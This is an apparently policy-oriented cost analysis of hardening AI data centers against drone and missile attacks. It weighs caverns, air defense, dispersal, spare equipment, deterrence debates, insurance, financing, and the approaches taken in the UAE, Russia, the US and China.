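A mid-priced cavern or blast-resistant hall adds $5.4 billion to the cost of a gigawatt site. The owner could instead spend that money on air defense, on spreading the computers over several sites, or on spare equipment.

The only air defense price available for comparison is Ukraine's figure of $3 million for a Patriot interceptor missile. The cavern's $5.4 billion cost would buy 1,800 interceptors, but no launchers, radars or crews. If each interceptor stopped one of the $30,000 drones in DroneXL's headline, an attacker could exhaust the stock with $54 million of drones. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are better suited to cheap drones, but no published price covers a system for a whole AI campus.

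Concrete remains in place after an attack, though it may need repairs. Air defense can protect the power plant, the transmission lines and the nearest town as well as the data center, and it can move if the threat does. A government would therefore often buy air defense anyway, and the owner of a data center would benefit without paying the full price.

Spreading a gigawatt of capacity over ten sites helps when the attacker has only enough weapons, or enough information, to destroy a few. It does not lower the average loss if each site is as likely to be hit as a single large one would have been. An owner could run about 1,080 megawatts in ordinary halls for the yearly cost of 1,000 megawatts in a cavern. If those 1,080 megawatts were spread equally over ten sites, an attack that destroyed two would leave about 860 megawatts working.

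That comparison makes dispersal look cheaper than it is, because ten sites need ten sets of staff, grid connections and long-distance fiber. Nobody has published an estimate of that extra cost. Training one large model across distant sites is also harder than training it on a single network. Dispersal suits services that answer many separate requests, since operators can send those to whichever site still works.

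The sites also have to be far apart. Amazon's separate zones within the UAE gave customers little protection, while copies in other regions were much more useful. A country as small as the UAE cannot put much distance between its sites, although even moderate distance forces an attacker to find and hit more targets.

**Spare transformers** are the best value. A spare for each main transformer at a gigawatt site costs about $0.1 million per megawatt, or $14,000 per megawatt a year. If spares cut the wait for new transformers by two years, they save $15.6 million per megawatt in the cost of idle equipment and buildings. They break even if the chance of losing the transformers is about one in a thousand each year. This may overstate the saving, since some owners could move their chips to another site or pay for faster delivery. But spares also help after fires, storms and manufacturing faults,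 so owners can have reason to buy them even if they don't expect a war.

Buying a second set of chips to keep in storage is not worth the price. It would cost $26 million per megawatt, nearly five times as much as the cavern, and the chips would lose their value while stored. An owner with that much money would do better to run the extra chips at another site.

| Option for a gigawatt site | Price | Where it works best | Where it fails |
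| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cavern or blast-resistant hall | $3.2–7.6 billion | Repeated attacks on one valuable site | Weapons heavier than the design allows for |
| Air defense | No price for a whole site; $3 million per Patriot interceptor | Protecting a wider area | Large numbers of cheap drones |
| Ten distant sites | No published price | Attackers with few weapons | Pulse over a whole continent |
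| Spare transformers and a quarter of the coolers | $0.3–0.6 billion | Damage to outdoor equipment | Loss of the chips |

An owner facing a moderate risk should probably start with spares, then protect the computers themselves, and pay for a full cavern only if the site has to keep working through an attack. The cheaper measures also reduce how much a cavern would add. If spare transformers have already cut a likely outage from years to months, putting concrete around the installed ones saves much less.

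### Bunkers and deterrence

We have so far assumed that the chance of attack, a, is the same with or without a bunker. That is reasonable for a drone attack on a cloud company. It may not be reasonable for an AI project that a rival government considers a threat to its survival, because the decision to build a bunker could affect whether and how the rival attacks.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in such a position. They expect rivals to use sabotage against any state that seems close to dominating them through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from spying and secret tampering to open cyberattacks, then strikes on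 data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities.

A bunker protects only against physical strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such strikes are "likely unnecessary" because hackers and insiders could do enough damage. On this view, a government that spent billions on bunkers and little on computer security would have bought the wrong protection.

They also argue that burying a data center would not work. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost would be several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and expanding the data center tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could sabotage the project during construction or threaten something else the builder values.

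Cost is the weakest of these objections. A gigawatt site in a shielded cavern would cost about $45 billion, including $6.9 billion for protection. At that rate, $300 billion would buy almost 7 gigawatts, with about $46 billion going to protection. Most of the money would buy computers and ordinary equipment that the state would have to buy anyway.

The objection about time is much stronger. Large surface campuses take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so a project that takes three to five times as long would need 3 to 18 years. Excavation at the pace of Singapore's Jurong caverns would take 6 to 15 years. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which also defends MAIM, says large data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily, but this objection is weaker for a site beside a big river or the sea.

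A long construction period gives a rival many chances to act. If sabotage has a 10% chance of ending the project each year, a cavern that takes six years has a 53% chance of completion. The delay removes years of protection even if failed projects cost the builder nothing. If each failure loses the whole premium, the break-even roughly doubles, to 3.5 points a year. However, an unfinished cavern is a poor target for bombs, because it is mostly empty and the expensive chips arrive last. Sabotage of machinery or suppliers might delay the work without ending it. Meanwhile, the current generation of chips would be running on the surface, where they would be easier to hit.

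A rival that cannot destroy a buried data center with a few drones could use a heavier weapon, attack the power supply, or threaten a port or military base, which hardening the data center would not protect. The opposing argument is that each of these is a bigger decision than sending a few drones, and a government willing to disable an exposed data center might be unwilling to start a wider war over a buried one. A state determined to develop advanced AI first could accept the delay of burying its computers and disconnecting them from the internet, which would also make it harder for rivals to learn what it was doing.

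Whether hardening data centers would make war less likely is disputed. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare bunkers to defenses against nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because each feared that a protected rival could strike first. They want formal understandings against fortifying data centers, and warn that even rumors of such work could cause alarm.

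*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more skeptical of MAIM. It argues that deterrence risks military escalation and would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A bunker could then weaken that threat too, and give the rival a reason to strike before the bunker was finished.

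The opposite analogy is the hardened missile silo, which discourages a first strike because the attacker cannot expect it to succeed. It fits a data center that runs a country's hospitals, banks or military logistics, where protection removes an easy target without threatening anyone. The comparison with missile defense fits a secret project to build superintelligence. The two kinds of site could look identical from above, so outsiders might need to inspect them to tell which is which. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes such inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

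These views lead to very different values for the same cavern. If a′ is the yearly chance of attack once the cavern exists, the reduction in the chance of loss is

a − a′ × (1 − e)

The next table assumes a 5% yearly chance that an attack would destroy an unprotected site. All the probabilities are illustrative. To pay for itself, the cavern would have to cut that yearly chance by 1.8 percentage points.

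| How the rival responds | Yearly chance of attack on the cavern | Share of attacks survived | Reduction in yearly chance of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not change its plans | 5% | 80% | 4.0 points |
| Attacks less often because success is unlikely | 2% | 80% | 4.6 points |
| Attacks more often out of alarm | 15% | 80% | 2.0 points |
| Attacks much more often | 30% | 80% | −1.0 points |
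| Uses heavier weapons | 5% | 20% | 1.0 point |

A cavern that survives 80% of attacks provides no net benefit if building it makes an attack five times as likely. If the cavern survives 95% of attacks, an attack would have to become twenty times as likely to cancel the benefit.

A government might pay for a smaller reduction in risk than a company would, because it values more than the equipment. If it valued keeping a gigawatt site at $1 trillion, the cavern would justify its yearly cost of $0.7 billion if it cut the yearly chance of losing the site by just 0.07 percentage points. But a rival that put a similar value on destroying the site would also spend and risk much more to attack it. The break-even calculation leaves out the harm that a wider war would do to everyone else.

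## Who would pay

A large cloud company could afford to protect a gigawatt site, but it has little commercial reason to. Much of the benefit goes to the country, and rivals without bunkers can build faster and charge less. Governments would therefore probably have to pay for most protection meant to keep a site running through a war, or order owners to build it. In the UAE and Russia, where attacks in 2026 prompted plans for underground sites, state-linked companies are leading the work.

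### Cloud companies and AI developers

In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Congress gives the Pentagon roughly $20 billion a year for military construction, including family housing. The table compares both figures with the middle estimates for protecting one gigawatt of data center capacity.

| Protection for one gigawatt | Price | Share of Amazon's yearly capital spending | Share of a year's US military construction |
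| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shielded surface hall | $1.8 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| New cavern or blast-resistant hall | $5.4 billion | 2.7% | 27% |
| New cavern with a steel shield | $6.9 billion | 3.5% | 35% |

One cavern would be a small expense for Amazon but a very large one for the Pentagon. Amazon builds many sites, though, and protecting all of them would cost far more than 3%. If the whole $200 billion went into AI data centers (some of it pays for warehouses and other things), it would buy about 5.3 gigawatts on the surface or 4.6 gigawatts in caverns, so choosing caverns would mean giving up about 650 megawatts of computers.

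Competition makes it hard for an owner to accept the cost of hardening. A cavern adds about 8% to a site's yearly cost, or $0.7 million per megawatt. If customers see no difference between computing from a cavern and computing from a shed, the cheaper site sets the price and the cavern's owner absorbs the extra cost. Opening late could cost the owner even more.

An AI developer that trains its own models has a somewhat stronger reason to pay, because losing a site could also mean losing any lead it has over its rivals.

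Companies also can't buy every kind of protection. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, told the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) that private firms in Russia could not buy anti-drone defenses until recently, and still lack people who know how to use them. American law leaves jamming and shooting down drones almost entirely to government agencies. Owners in both countries can build concrete barriers themselves, but they depend on the state for much of the active defense.

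### Landlords and lenders

Many AI developers rent their data centers. The landlord owns the building and the tenant often owns the computers, so the landlord would build the walls but may own less than a third of what they protect.

At baseline prices, a landlord has $12 million per megawatt at risk. For the landlord alone, a cavern breaks even only if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the site by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for a company that owns everything. The landlord could charge a higher rent to cover the difference. The ordinary building costs its owner about $1.6 million per megawatt a year, so the cavern's extra $0.7 million would raise the rent by around 45%. That would add only 8% to the tenant's total cost, but it looks like a bad deal next to other halls on the market.

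Debt creates a similar problem. Suppose a subsidiary owns the site and borrowed 80% of the price without a guarantee from its parent company. If an attack destroys the site, the parent loses the 20% it invested, or $7.6 million per megawatt, and the lender may lose the rest.

The table shows how the break-even for a $5.4 million cavern depends on who pays for it. It includes only the equipment, the building and, in the last row, an assumed national loss.

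| Who pays for the cavern | Loss at risk, $ million per MW | Break-even reduction in yearly chance of loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the building and computers | 38 | 1.8 points |
| Landlord who owns only the building | 12 | 5.9 points |
| Tenant who owns only the computers | 26 | 2.7 points |
| Owner who has borrowed 80% | 7.6 | 9.2 points |
| Lender of that 80% | 30.4 | 2.3 points |
| State that counts a national loss as large as the private one | 76 | 0.9 points |

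The lender has much more to lose than the borrower and can make protection a condition of the loan, but lenders usually ask for insurance instead. Allianz Commercial (2026), an insurer, calls comprehensive cover a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects.

Charles-Marie Delpuech, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, expects gaps in that cover to affect lending (Delpuech, 2026, *Viewpoint*). Delpuech suggests that lenders may come to prefer sites that owners can credibly restore after a loss. Owners would then have at least as much reason to buy spare transformers and coolers as to build bunkers.

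### Why a state may want more protection

If an attack stops a data center that serves hospitals, banks and the military, the whole country bears the damage. The owner may lose revenue and pay some compensation, but it doesn't pay for canceled surgeries or grounded aircraft. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction.

Suppose a cavern costs $0.7 million per megawatt a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a site by 1.2 percentage points. The owner avoids an average loss of 0.012 × $38 million = $0.46 million per megawatt a year, which is less than the cavern costs, so the owner should not build it. A state that also counts a national loss equal to the owner's gets a benefit of $0.91 million, which justifies the cost.

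The state needs to cover only the gap of about $0.25 million per megawatt a year, equivalent to $1.9 million per megawatt up front. For a gigawatt, a $1.9 billion grant would be enough to get a $5.4 billion cavern built.

The grant is hard to set because the owner knows more about its own costs and plans than the government does, and it gains by claiming that it would never have built any protection. A government that pays too readily would fund protection that some companies would have built anyway. An owner may also build less protection because it expects the state to defend the site or rescue the company after an attack.

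A law that applied to every new site would cost the treasury less and stop unprotected domestic rivals from undercutting protected ones. But it would favor companies with existing halls, which would be exempt, and some projects would move abroad.

### War insurance

Insurance could in principle give owners a reason to harden their data centers. An insurer that expected fewer claims from a data center in a cavern could charge its owner a lower premium, but only if the policy covered the kind of attack the cavern protects against.

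Standard commercial property policies typically exclude war and terrorism, as the broker Lockton explains in *Physical damage and business interruption*. Owners have to buy specialist cover for these risks, which comes in different types.

- Sabotage and terrorism policies generally require a political, ideological or religious motive, so a claim can fail if nobody can establish who carried out the attack.
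- War risk policies cover military conflict, though often only its traditional forms.
- Political violence policies are the broadest and cover war-like events as well as riots and insurrection.

None of these necessarily pays when the grid fails but the data hall is undamaged. To be covered for that, an owner needs an extension for business interruption without physical damage. A protected data center would need this extension more than most, because its most likely loss is an outage caused by damage outside its walls.

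The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose sharply in 2026. A policy that pays up to $100 million cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April, Joe Peiser of the broker Aon said in the interview *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). The yearly rate therefore rose from 0.25% to 5% of the insured amount.

If an owner could insure a whole site at 5%, insurance would cost $1.9 million per megawatt a year, or 22% of the site's ordinary yearly cost. A cavern would pay for itself if the insurer lowered the rate for it from 5% to about 3.2%. At the pre-war rate, insurance cost less than $0.1 million per megawatt, so no discount could have paid for a cavern.

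But owners can't buy that much cover. Peiser said the most Aon could probably arrange for one property had fallen from $3 billion to $100 million. At baseline prices, $100 million would replace 2.6 megawatts of capacity. Even if an insurer gave a gigawatt cavern its $100 million policy for free, the owner would save $5 million a year in premiums, while the protection costs $700 million a year.

The war insurance market was also small before it shrank. Peiser estimated that global insurers had $50 billion of war policies active in the Middle East, sold at the earlier, lower prices. Fully insuring one gigawatt site would require coverage equal to three quarters of that total.

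The 5% rate reflects more than the chance that a site will be destroyed. It includes the insurer's costs and profit, and a charge for the risk that one war produces many claims at once. A $100 million policy could also pay out in full after damage to a small part of a large campus. Peiser gave his figures during the fighting, so they may be a poor guide to peacetime prices.

Ordinary cover is much easier to find, but it also falls short of the value of the largest sites. Aon's data center program reached $5 billion in capacity in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Ups Data Center Lifecycle Program Capacity Again* (2026). The same month, the broker Willis estimated that the world market could offer a large project at most $15 billion, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). Delpuech puts the insurable value of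 a single campus at $20 billion to $30 billion. These figures are roughly consistent with the report in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) that up to half the value of a large campus may be uninsured.

Owners already carry much of the risk themselves, which is why Amazon had to absorb the damage to its Gulf data centers. An uninsured owner has the strongest financial reason to build walls. Full insurance at a flat price would remove that incentive, because the owner would pay the same premium with or without a bunker.

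A blast-resistant hall might also earn a discount on ordinary insurance. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Howden found 20 US locations contained around 80% of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hailstorms in the past ten years. Thick concrete would help protect halls in those places from storms, even if they were never attacked.

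Governments can cover risks that private insurers refuse. In 1942 the United States set up the War Damage Corporation, which insured private property against enemy attack. The current US terrorism insurance program is narrower. As Lockton notes, it covers only acts that the government certifies as terrorism, and only inside the country, so it could not have helped Amazon in Bahrain. A new program could charge lower premiums for hardened sites, which would encourage companies to protect them without a separate grant.

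### Customers who need protected capacity

Some customers may pay extra for computing that survives an attack. In July 2026, VSK, a large Russian insurance company, was looking for a data center supplier and wanted a facility that could withstand drones, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). VSK no longer considered Tier III, the usual industry standard for reliability, to be enough. Tier III requires that operators can maintain equipment without shutting down, but it doesn't cover explosions.

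Most such customers need far less than a gigawatt. A bank's essential records and payment systems might run on a megawatt or two, and housing them in a cavern would cost around $1 million a year extra. A customer who only needs to recover data later can store a copy in another country for much less.

Small protected sites are a plausible business, but gigawatt ones are doubtful because someone who uses a chatbot for homework won't pay more to keep it available in wartime. An operator could put a protected section of, say, 50 megawatts inside an ordinary campus and charge only the customers who use it.

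### The UAE's redesigned campus

The UAE planned its 5-gigawatt AI project as a single campus of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. It will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to four of Reuters' six sources for an article in The Straits Times. The redesign includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and is likely to include extra backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting some data halls underground.

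Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, is going ahead at the original site, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It is too late to put those halls in a cavern. Concrete around the outdoor coolers and transformers would cost roughly $0.9 to $1.9 billion for the full gigawatt, or 3 to 6% of its $30 billion price.

There are more options for the other four gigawatts. Putting all of them in caverns or blast-resistant halls would add about $13 billion to $30 billion, but the reported plan is to put only some of the sites underground. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast, so the most sensitive halls might have to be built well away from Abu Dhabi.

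Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect cost or timing, or how close officials were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and it continually reviews the details for security and resilience. The Reuters report and G42's statement could both be true, since the reported changes mostly concern later phases.

The gap between private and national interests is unusually small in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The government wants to keep the country's reputation as a safe place to invest, which is worth more to the UAE than to any one tenant. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the government is also weighing similar changes to Dubai's new main airport.

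Nobody has disclosed how the UAE and its American partners, which include OpenAI and Oracle, would divide the cost of protecting the site. The partners could argue that air defense is the host country's job, and the UAE could reply that American involvement made the site a target.

### Russia's underground plans

In the fall of 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centers belonging to Yandex and Sberbank, two of Russia's largest technology users. On the day of the first attack on a Sberbank site, a deputy head of the state-owned telecom company Rostelecom called for a "doomsday" data center, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom operator Rostelecom proposes 'doomsday' backup data center to restore services* (2026). The proposed site would store backups, so it would be a much smaller project than an AI training campus.

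By November, Rostelecom was in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building a joint underground data center. Experts cited in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) said Nornickel could contribute its experience of underground construction and mine safety. Rostelecom's first level of protection is a backup copy of the data, the second is computing spread over distant sites, and the third is the underground hall. The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Rostelecom fits the design to each client's needs and budget, which suggests that it expects clients to pay.

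The companies have not disclosed the joint site's capacity or price. Denis Patrikeev of the consultancy iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground data center costs 30 to 40% more to build than a surface one of similar capacity and reliability, according to the trade site ServerNews (2026). The extra money pays for mining, waterproofing and ventilation. This would add $3.6 million to $4.8 million per megawatt to the baseline facility cost, which is within the $3.2 million to $7.6 million estimated earlier for a new cavern. Patrikeev expects the main clients to be state bodies and large companies that cannot tolerate an outage.

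Rostelecom plans another data center, with a capacity of 100 megawatts, for about 100 billion rubles, or $1.2 billion, according to www1.ru's *Rostelecom is building a 100 MW data center for 100 billion rubles* (2026). If all of that went to construction, building underground would add 30 billion to 40 billion rubles ($370 million to $500 million). The actual increase would probably be smaller, because Rostelecom's last large site cost the same per megawatt with servers included, which suggests that this budget covers servers too.

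The Russian government has so far relied more on instructions than on money. In October its digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from drones. They apply to existing and new sites, whoever owns them, and sort critical ones into three categories, the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported. Under the recommendations, walls should protect the computer halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments. According to a second CNews article (2026), experts expect the measures to raise the price of data center services by up to 10%, so customers would pay.

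A November decree also orders operators to set aside 10% of their space and capacity in case the state needs it, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). This reserve doesn't make any building stronger, but if it stood idle without compensation, it would cost the owner about as much each year as a cavern would.

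### How the United States could pay

During the Cold War, the US government paid a private company, AT&T, for a hardened telephone network. AT&T built switching centers and cable stations with thick concrete, blast doors and spring-mounted equipment. Many were underground, and some served AUTOVON, a military telephone network that began operating in the 1960s. The Pentagon leased the service, so it paid for the protection through its service charges instead of a construction grant.

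Unlike cloud companies, AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose approved prices covered its costs plus a return on its investment. For most of that period, no rival without hardened facilities could take its long-distance customers. A cloud company would need a long government contract to be similarly sure of recovering its costs. If the contract ended after five years and nobody else wanted the protection, the yearly cost of the protection would double.

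The government has several ways to pay today, though Congress created none of them specifically to harden private data centers.

**Cloud contracts** come closest to the AT&T model. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. The extra yearly cost of a gigawatt cavern would use more than two fifths of that, leaving too little for computing. Protecting 100 megawatts would cost about $70 million a year, which is much more realistic.

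**Military construction** funding suits a site the Pentagon would own. The premium for a 100-megawatt cavern is about $540 million, similar to the price of a major base project. A vault around only the computers would cost $40 million to $90 million. A gigawatt site would cost $43 billion with its chips, more than two years of the entire military construction budget.

**Federal land** is a weak subsidy because land is such a small part of the cost that getting it free would barely help pay for a cavern. The Department of Energy has selected sites for AI data centers, and the Air Force offered land at five bases in 2025. A base would also provide guards and perhaps air defense, but it is more likely to be attacked in a war than other sites are. Stargate UAE faces this risk because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base.

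**Taxes** currently favor spending on servers over spending on buildings. American companies can deduct the full cost of servers in the year they install them, but must spread the cost of an ordinary commercial building over 39 years. At a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 10%, an immediate deduction is worth 21 cents per dollar spent, while one spread over 39 years is worth about 5 cents. Letting owners deduct the cost of protection immediately would therefore be worth about $0.85 million per megawatt for a cavern that costs $5.4 million per megawatt. That would help persuade owners who were already close to building one, but on its own it wouldn't persuade many others.

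State tax breaks could do more to get owners to pay for hardening. Dozens of states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6%, the exemption saves the owner $1.6 million per megawatt on the baseline computers, and saves it more whenever it replaces them. In return, a state could require a protected vault, which would cost $0.4 million to $0.9 million per megawatt, and the owner would still be better off than without the exemption. But states compete for data centers, so an owner could choose a state that offers the exemption without this requirement.

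**Permits** could require protection without any public money. American nuclear rules offer a precedent for limiting that duty. They do not require reactor owners to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, on the principle that national defense is the government's job, but designers of new reactors must assess the crash of a large airliner. Under a similar division, data center owners might have to protect against truck bombs and small drones, and the government against missiles.

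### Whether China's calculation is different

A government that directs construction can take losses to the whole country into account without persuading a private owner to do so. It can also order every company to follow the same rule, so none gains by leaving its site exposed. China did something like this from 1964, when its Third Front campaign put factories in remote inland areas, some in mountains and caves, for fear of war with the United States or the Soviet Union. The campaign was very expensive, and many of the factories later struggled because they were far from suppliers and customers.

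China's AI industry is only partly state-directed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with each other and, like American companies, care about cost and speed. But Tencent has built a data center in tunnels inside a mountain in Guizhou province, so a commercial company in China can have reasons to build underground.

By ChinaTalk's estimates, building in China costs about 60% as much as in the United States. If the same ratio held for excavation, a cavern priced at $5.4 million per megawatt would cost $3.2 million in China, and would break even at about 1.3 points instead of 1.8. American export controls could lower the break-even point further by making lost chips hard to replace. If replacements cost twice the baseline price, the break-even point would fall to about 0.7 points.

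Scarce chips also make delay more damaging, because a country short of computing power can't easily leave its best machines in storage while crews dig. If Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, as chips from Nvidia's competitors often do, each unit of computing also needs more cooling and power equipment and a bigger cavern. State direction makes it easier to collect the money for a bunker, but it doesn't reduce what the country spends on steel and crews or the time it loses.
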